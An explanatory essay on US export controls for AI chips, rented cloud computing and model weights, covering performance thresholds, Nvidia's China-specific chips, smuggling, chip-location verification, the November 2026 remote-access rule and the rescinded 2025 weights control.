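US export controls attach duties to hardware. A company must get a licence from the Commerce Department before shipping an advanced AI chip to China, and the chip's specifications largely determine whether this requirement applies. The exporter does not have to work out how much training the buyer plans or what the resulting model could do.

Officials can apply such a rule fairly easily because designers such as Nvidia publish a chip's speed before they sell it, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture the most advanced processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that governments had implemented export controls more fully than any other means of enforcement.

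### How the limits measure a chip

The main measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP. As Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* explains, it starts from the chip's listed speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score for either format. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H20, a later chip it designed for China, at 148 trillion:

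A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

TPP is the speed of one chip, not a total like the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's rule.

The second measure, *performance density*, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It stops companies from avoiding a speed limit by selling smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 is much slower than an A100, but if its area is only 250 square millimetres, its density is 8, higher than the A100's 6. A buyer could fit several of them into the space of one large chip and get more computation.

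### Chips designed to stay under the limits

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on what is now called TPP *and* could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the data-rate condition because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The A100 met both conditions, with a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

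Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both chips were legal to sell because the rule covered only chips that met its conditions for both processing speed and data exchange rate, and Nvidia had lowered the exchange rate.

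| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits |
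| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case sales to China in 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Congress close to banning sales to China |

The slower links did not prevent serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on links and added one on performance density. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to give the government at least advance notice for chips in a lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. These limits ended sales of the A800 and H800.

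Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 if its silicon is the same size as the H100's, so it fell outside both bands. A customer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H800, so the 2023 rule limited training far more effectively than the 2022 rule had.

The controls restrained inference less than training. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, and the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100.

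### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence because of its memory and link speeds. In July it rescinded the requirement. MacKenzie reported in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, an advocacy group's account, that the administration was also considering lifting controls on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

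In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule let officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 limit. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the rule's safeguards would not stop China's AI industry from catching up or its military from using the chips. According to Lawfare, McGuire thought the only sensible policy was to stop exporting AI chips to China altogether.

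The H20 did not change between April and July 2025. The specifications let officials identify precisely which chips they meant, but the choice of limit depended on what the administration wanted from China and from Nvidia. An agency that can tighten a technical limit quickly can also loosen it quickly.

### Limits in the annual defence bill

Congress responded by trying to write limits into law. Its first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer chips to American buyers first. With White House support, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, and Congress dropped the act from the 2025 defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

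The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence bill on 8 December 2026. The Business Times reported the next day that the House's final version contained three export control bills and that Congress was on course to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act deals with chip sales, the Chip Security Act with smuggling, and the MATCH Act with chipmaking machines. Until the bill becomes law, existing US policy still allows H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

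A version of the AI Overwatch Act from June, in Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how legislators had learned from the earlier chips. It divides data-centre chips into two classes:

- "Covered" chips need a licence. They include chips above the lower limits of the 2023 rule, and any chip with a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second.
- "Restricted" chips cannot get a licence for China at all. They include chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21.

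The memory limit covers the H20, whatever its total processing performance (TPP). The H200 is covered but not restricted, because its TPP is 15,824 and its performance density is about 19. Blackwell chips such as the B200 are restricted.

The June text also has a clause aimed at chips designed to stay within the rule's limits. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted once it passes the lower limits on TPP and density. Nvidia could not design a new chip with a TPP of 20,000 and sell it to China alongside the H200. It could still apply to sell a new chip like the H20, because this clause does not limit memory speed.

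For covered chips, officials would have to certify to Congress that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale. The June text would also cancel existing licences and bar new ones until two weeks after the government sends Congress a strategy for the AI race. If that provision became law, H200 sales would stop for a time as well.

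Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, says it would put Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. A July article on his website reported that the Senate had shortened the ban on those chips from two years to 18 months, and that the technology industry strongly opposed all three bills (Senator Jim Banks).

The main disagreement is over how China would respond. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for looser controls, saying that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will build up Chinese suppliers. Supporters of the bills answer that China will develop its own chips anyway, and that American chips would help its AI companies in the meantime. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's chip industry and very loose ones leave room for evasion. The model does not show where current policy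 lies between these extremes. The June text would rightly require the government to study whether China would reduce its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, but the study would come after the ban.

### Smuggling

Limits on chip sales work only if the chips stay with the approved buyers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Ansari quotes an assessment that most observers consider diversion "relatively small and insignificant".

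Both could be true, since even a small share of world chip sales is a lot of computing power. Running together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 140,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about two days. Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so probably nobody has used them this way, but a single developer could reach the same total with a fraction of them by running them for longer.

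Prosecutors have brought several cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales. In a 2026 indictment, federal prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Business Times reports that senators questioned Huang in early December over whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China, and that the hearing increased support for the three bills. Days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced larger export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

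These cases show that chips are smuggled on a commercial scale, but they don't reliably indicate the total, because prosecutors see only the schemes that fail. The controls give officials no way to check where a chip is after it is sold. Ansari notes that analysts can find suspicious routes in customs data and may see that a country is importing far more chips than its data centres could use. This can lead investigators to an intermediary, but not to an individual chip.

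### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described it as requiring companies such as Nvidia to include technology that verifies a chip's location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. In early December 2026 it was part of the defence bill but not yet law.

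Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also from June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must let someone reliably check whether a buyer has illegally diverted the chip. It need not be part of the chip, so the department could accept regular audits at the buyer's data centre, or statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for. The department could also require software that makes each chip answer signals from servers in known places.

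The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and make companies report chips that fail the check. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would help "detect and prevent smuggling". The June wording would help much more with detection than with prevention, because it does not let the department require a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip from working in the wrong country. A smuggled chip would keep working, and officials would have to act against the people who moved it.

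### How a signal can locate a chip

Location software can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. If the round trip takes time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most:

distance ≤ c × t / 2

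The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers 300,000 kilometres in a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km

Suppose a company has a licence to use its chips in Singapore. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, so if a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that proves the chip is not in mainland China.

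Real networks make the limit looser, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment adds delay. If a chip is 300 kilometres from the landmark but the cable is 400 kilometres long, the signal spends 4 milliseconds in the fibre on the round trip. Add 2 milliseconds for equipment, and the formula gives a maximum distance of 900 kilometres, three times the true one. This hardly matters in Singapore but matters a great deal in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule China out.

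A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the landmark but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the chip can only appear farther away than it is. This makes the method harder to defeat than GPS, whose signals a smuggler can fake. The weak point is that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could put a cheap device near the landmark to answer for a chip in another country. A slow or missing reply may also be caused by smuggling, a network fault or a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet, and officials would need audits to tell which.

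### Which on-chip mechanisms exist

Ansari classes software-based location checks as a "near-term" mechanism, meaning they need engineering work but no new research. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign replies. Several more ambitious proposals also build on features of existing chips, but these features are easily mistaken for finished mechanisms.

| Purpose | What existing chips have | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
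|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a chip | Protected area that can sign replies | Landmark servers and software | Near-term |
| Count training operations | Performance counters on the H100 | Counters that an owner cannot alter | Requires research |
| Prove what a training run did | Protected computing on a single chip | The same protection across thousands of chips | Requires research |
| Switch a chip off if its licence expires | Checks on signed software at start-up | A switch that resists physical attack | Requires research |
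| Limit how many chips can work together | Fast links within fixed groups | Limits built into the chip | Speculative |

Counters on the H100 already record how many operations the chip performs, and compute thresholds are set in operations. But Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and software can access them, so an owner who wanted to under-report training might be able to change the figures.

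One design for an off-switch would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to halt part of it when a digital licence runs out. The blocks would use 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in total, which is 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for proper defences against attack. Another design would slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired.

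Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Chips already in data centres would not have these controls. A law meant to produce results in 2027 therefore has to rely on location software and inspections.

The security these mechanisms need depends on who might attack them. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack mostly through software, while a state could open a chip in a laboratory and edit its circuits. Even a state could not easily do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore recommends mechanisms that leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of waiting for ones that nobody can break.

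### Security and cost

Nvidia has mainly objected that any built-in means of control makes a chip less secure. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would help hackers and hostile governments. Foreign buyers might also stop trusting American chips. In July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, but Nvidia denied there were any.

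The June wording of the Chip Security Act addresses most of the first objection. It rules out kill switches and anything else that would seriously weaken a chip's security, and it does not let the department require new hardware for checking location. A hacker could do far less with a function that signs a random number than with a command that can shut down a data centre. Some risk remains, because the software needs updates and a flaw in it could affect many customers at once. Under the bill, the department would also study whether later, stronger mechanisms would create new weaknesses.

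It does less to win foreign companies' trust. A foreign company may not want the US government to hold a list of its chips, especially if its own country restricts what data can go abroad. The bill tells the department to be flexible where such laws apply. The original version, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), said that in return, officials might allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries if they could detect smuggling. That would benefit an honest buyer in Malaysia, for example, but the bill does not guarantee it.

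Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips. Staff to investigate missing replies and inspect data centres would probably cost much more. Under the June wording, the department would have to study costs before choosing a mechanism. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

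By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in the chip's replies to Nvidia's servers, which weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. But a customer who plans to smuggle chips will not install optional software, so the software does not replace a legal requirement.

### What a chip rule cannot see

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip was. An H200 in an approved data centre sends the same reply whether its owner is forecasting the weather, running a chatbot or training a model to find flaws in other people's software.

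Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who disguises the work. The classifiers also do not show what a training run is for, since a developer training a medical model may use the same chips in the same way as one training a cyberweapon.

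A limit on each chip's performance also does not limit the total computing power a company can assemble. About 21,000 H20s have the same peak speed as 10,000 A100s. The buyer pays more for chips, electricity and networking, and may lose some efficiency, but a company with enough money can still train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Export controls make large training runs in China slower and more expensive, but do not cap their size.

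The controls also do not apply to a developer using its chips in the United States, as most leading laboratories do. The June text of the Chip Security Act expressly excludes chips in the United States. OpenAI could have complied with every export rule and still run the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a cloud service. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the chip controls alone did not stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power this way.

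## Rules on rented computing power

Until November 2026, US export law largely did not restrict rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips lawfully and rent out their computing power to a laboratory in Shanghai.

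The rules on buying chips were stricter than those on renting them. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company based in China even if the chips were going somewhere else. The Shanghai laboratory therefore could not fill its own building in Malaysia with advanced chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent chips in someone else's building. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

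### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, to get a licence if they know the chip will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The requirement applies to the transfer of the chip, not to the sale of computing power. Officials decide applications case by case.

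A licence can become necessary long after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company. The owner or operator then needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale, and that the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

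Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to operators that plan to keep buying Nvidia chips, but a weaker one to those that already have all they need. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

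Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. The only exemption based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These need no licence because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

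A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from that part if the exporter files reports. They still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power in those countries to Chinese customers.

### How much is "significant"

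The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed that the chip controls use, added up across all the chips a customer can access. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

A customer with access to 759 H200s is therefore over the threshold. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model would have come to 2.7 times the threshold.

Dividing by 16 converts the threshold into 16-bit operations, which gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a customer just under the threshold could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's figure for systemic risk, in about 386 days. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a fairly large model while staying under the threshold, but could not keep up with the leading laboratories.

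Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how much computation a customer gets. A company that rents 800 H200s for one hour exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 7,000 times as much computation.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold figure and on how sites are added together. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It will have to interpret terms it did not draft, because the Treasury Department and the National Security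 Council wrote the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they knew of no precedent for this (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

### The 2024 proposal to identify customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large model with abilities that could help in cyberattacks. California's SB 1047 contained a similar duty for data centres that applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

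Neither took effect. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the department had not finished its own rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reports on training, but the identity checks rested separately on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. No final rule was known by early December 2026.

| | Customer's identity | Volume of computation | Purpose |
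|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Verify who foreign customers are | Recognise a large training run | Judge whether the model could help in cyberattacks |
| SB 1047 | Verify who large customers are | Enough to train a covered model | Not part of the trigger |
| November 2026 rule | Find the headquarters, owners and ultimate parent | More than 12 million TPP | Needed only for the recommender exemption |

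The 2024 proposal required the most difficult judgement. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024), Dean Ball asked how a cloud company was supposed to know what a model might be able to do before anyone had trained it, and doubted that even the developer would always know. The 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem because an operator needs to know whom it serves and how many chips they can use, but does not have to predict what the resulting model will do.

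### What an operator can find out

The volume of computing a customer uses is the easiest fact to establish. Cloud companies charge by type of chip and time, so they can calculate a customer's TPP from their own billing records without looking at the customer's data.

Purpose is much harder to verify. A Chinese video platform could rent 5,000 H200s abroad for its recommender system without a licence. If its researchers used 1,000 of them to train a language model, they would exceed the threshold, but the bill would stay the same. The operator could demand a written assurance or inspect the software on its machines. Customers would resist inspection, since many chose the service on the understanding that the operator would not look at their work. The exemption is understandable for commercial reasons, but it makes the rule depend on the customer's purpose, which the rest of the rule does not.

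Customers can also hide their identity by renting through another company. A firm in Singapore might rent 3,000 chips and resell the time to a laboratory in Beijing. The rule covers this because it applies to indirect access. US export law also treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions. Even a careful operator would have trouble detecting that a reseller had lied about its customers.

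Even accurate ownership records may not be enough to determine whether a licence is required. A company based in Singapore might have Chinese founders and a Chinese investor with a 30 per cent stake. The operator's checks should find the investor, but the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and an owner without control does not necessarily change that. Similarly, operators might reasonably disagree about when a Chinese company has genuinely moved its headquarters abroad.

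BIS already relied on private companies for similar checks. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required recipients to screen their customers rigorously as a condition of a licence, so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. Those recipients are in China, where American officials have much less chance of verifying the screening.

### Splitting a training run

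The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a customer could stay below it by spreading its rentals. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H200s from each of five unrelated operators, each operator would bill for a TPP of about 11 million, which is below the threshold, but the total would be 55 million. If the five sites worked together without any loss, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 84 days.

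A developer that trained one model across all five would arguably make them linked data centres, and the threshold would apply to their total. But an operator that does not know about the other four has no reason to apply for a licence. Only an agency that collected records from all five, including records of customers below the threshold, could calculate that total.

Ball foresaw this problem in rules on customer identification. Ball argued that anyone who knows the published threshold can avoid identification by dividing a run into three or four parts, or perhaps millions, and staying below the threshold at each facility. Splitting works better against some rules than others. Under the 2024 proposal, it could have hidden a run's size, but each American provider would still have had to verify the foreign customer's identity.

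Ball did not claim that such splitting was already practical. It was unclear whether developers could train across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, how many sites they could use, and how far apart the sites could be. Ball still expected progress because nearly everyone in the field would benefit. Large companies struggle to get enough electricity in one place, universities and startups could pool small clusters, and Chinese developers need to make the most of limited hardware.

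The main technical obstacle is communication. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their changes to the model's weights. For the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, that means moving about 200 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second:

200 / 1.25 = 160 seconds

If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites then spend 160 seconds exchanging weights, the run takes 17 times as long as it would without the exchanges. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site takes about 500 steps on its own between exchanges. Those steps take 5,000 seconds, so a 160-second exchange adds only about 3 per cent. The sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to reach the same quality, and may get a worse model.

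Public examples suggest that it matters a lot who owns the sites. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several of its own data centres, so a company that controlled the buildings and the network between them could already split a frontier training run. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used machines from many independent suppliers to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the standard formula that took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25. A customer with 700 H200s at a single site could do the same work in about two and a half days, without splitting the run or crossing the threshold. However, INTELLECT-1 is two years old, so it is a poor guide to how large a run could be split this way today.

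The cost of evading the rule is a stronger deterrent for frontier runs than for smaller ones. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. If splitting the run required 50% more computation, the bill would rise to $21 million, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The same overhead would add $700 million to the cost of a run of 10^27 operations, about the size that David Sacks attributed to leading models. To finish that run in 90 days, even with no loss from splitting, the developer would need more than 460 separate rentals of 700 H200s. Someone would probably notice that many contracts or talk about them. Decentralised training is therefore a good reason to doubt that the rule can stop a determined developer from reaching 10^25 operations, but a much weaker reason to think it will fail against the largest runs.

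### The first weeks

Cloud companies and investors reacted before the deadline for licences. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by 5 December, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure includes delayed projects, some of which may go ahead once operators have licences. The underlying article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything related to China.

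Chinese laboratories may keep some access to chips abroad, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule allows rentals below the threshold. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and continue to run finished models abroad. Running a model is easier to divide among operators than training it, because separate copies can answer different users without exchanging weights.

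Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has quietly allowed this under both Biden and Trump. The November rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required American cloud companies to identify these customers. Congress may address the gap through the Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills that Nanos and colleagues expect next, which would extend export-control law to remote use.

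## Export control of model weights

Controls on chips and rented computing make it harder to train a powerful model, but they do not stop anyone from sending a finished one abroad. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department placed export controls on some model weights themselves. These would have been the first such controls, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. They never took practical effect.

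### What classification 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the list of items that can need an export licence. The entry covered the "parameters" (every value learned in training) of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total.

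BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Designs and supporting code are often public, but training new weights of this kind requires thousands of advanced chips. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world, and it thought controlling them would achieve nothing.

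| What the developer does with covered weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Sends them to a company based and located in one of 18 partner countries, such as Britain or Japan | No licence needed |
| Sends them to a partner-country company's site elsewhere, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | No licence needed if the site meets security conditions |
| Sends them to anyone else abroad | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse it |
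| Publishes them for everyone | No licence needed |
| Keeps them at home and sells answers to foreign customers | No licence needed |

The control also applied to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. A laboratory in the Gulf that used Nvidia chips could therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to a neighbouring country.

The rule counted some of the computation behind distillation, which the EU's count leaves out. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a student model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished answers from a teacher model whose weights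 were also unpublished. If the teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the student's total would have been at least 2.5 × 10^26, and it would have needed a licence.

### How open models set the scope

BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations when it wrote the rule, so exempting published weights had little effect at first. A second exemption, for closed models weaker than the best open one, mattered more. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

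The regulation made this comparison in training operations. Officials would identify the published model that performed best on widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the best published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, that figure would in effect replace 10^26 as the threshold. The estimate was not supposed to fall as training methods improved, so the threshold could only rise.

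The control therefore protected the lead that closed models had over open ones. A developer in any country, including China, could have narrowed the scope of the American rule by publishing a strong model. Because the rule measured operations rather than capability, it could also miss strong closed models. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that gave them more capability for the same computation. A developer with such methods could have used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that outperformed every open model, and in this example the model would have been exempt.

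Companies could also train an open model further, keep the result private and stay exempt if the extra training was small enough. The regulation allowed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher, but the explanation printed with it gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. If a company added 2.3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26, and the company would be exempt under the regulation but not under the explanation.

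*The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, overstates the case in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The models still covered would have been roughly those a foreign government most wanted to steal. The better criticism is that the scope depended on how models compared with each other rather than on how dangerous they were. If an open model had become good enough to help design a pathogen, the control would no longer have covered closed models trained with no more computation than it takes to match the open one.

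### Rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule's limits on chip sales treated most countries less favourably than the 18 partners, so the second reason applies to those limits at least as well as to the control on weights. The announcement contains no separate argument against controlling weights.

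The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement. The old rule remained formally in place for another 18 months, until BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. The November rule deals with chips, chip design and data centres. No new US export control aimed at model weights was known by early December 2026.

### What a weights file is like to regulate

A weights file is in some ways very well suited to export control. The developer knows exactly where the training run saved the file, and a transfer has a sender, a recipient and a time. Officials can establish that a transfer took place without judging what the recipient intends.

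The export of model weights is hard to control because they are so easy to copy. The imaginary model's 200 gigabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, and a fast connection can send them across a border in under three minutes. The copy works as well as the original, which stays in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. One stolen file can also be used on any number of machines, whereas a chip smuggler has to obtain and ship every chip.

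A thief can also change the file. Storing each value in four bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to 50 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and a little fine-tuning changes the values themselves. After either change, a search for an exact copy would find nothing. For models trained abroad, the regulation also covered versions that someone had compressed or trained further, but an investigator would still have to show where the new file came from.

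BIS planned to normally refuse licences outside the partner countries because the effects of a single failure could be permanent. It gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains the weights and keeps the model's full abilities indefinitely.

### Duties to guard and duties not to send

An export licence requirement restrains companies that would otherwise openly send weights abroad, for instance to a customer's data centre. It does little to prevent theft. Preventing theft requires a duty on the holder to keep the weights secure.

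California's SB 53 imposes such a duty by requiring large developers' safety frameworks to cover unreleased weights, but it sets no technical standard. The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to define which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand and to adopt measures to match. Like 4E091, the code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download.

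The 2025 rule set far more specific security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security required sites to store weights on machines that no other organisation used, keep usage logs, vet staff, run an insider-threat programme and have an accredited outside assessor confirm every year that they met federal security standards.

It also required limits on how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If the normal rate was high enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months, the site could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For the imaginary model, that rate is:

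200 × 10^9 bytes / 15.8 million seconds ≈ 13 kilobytes per second

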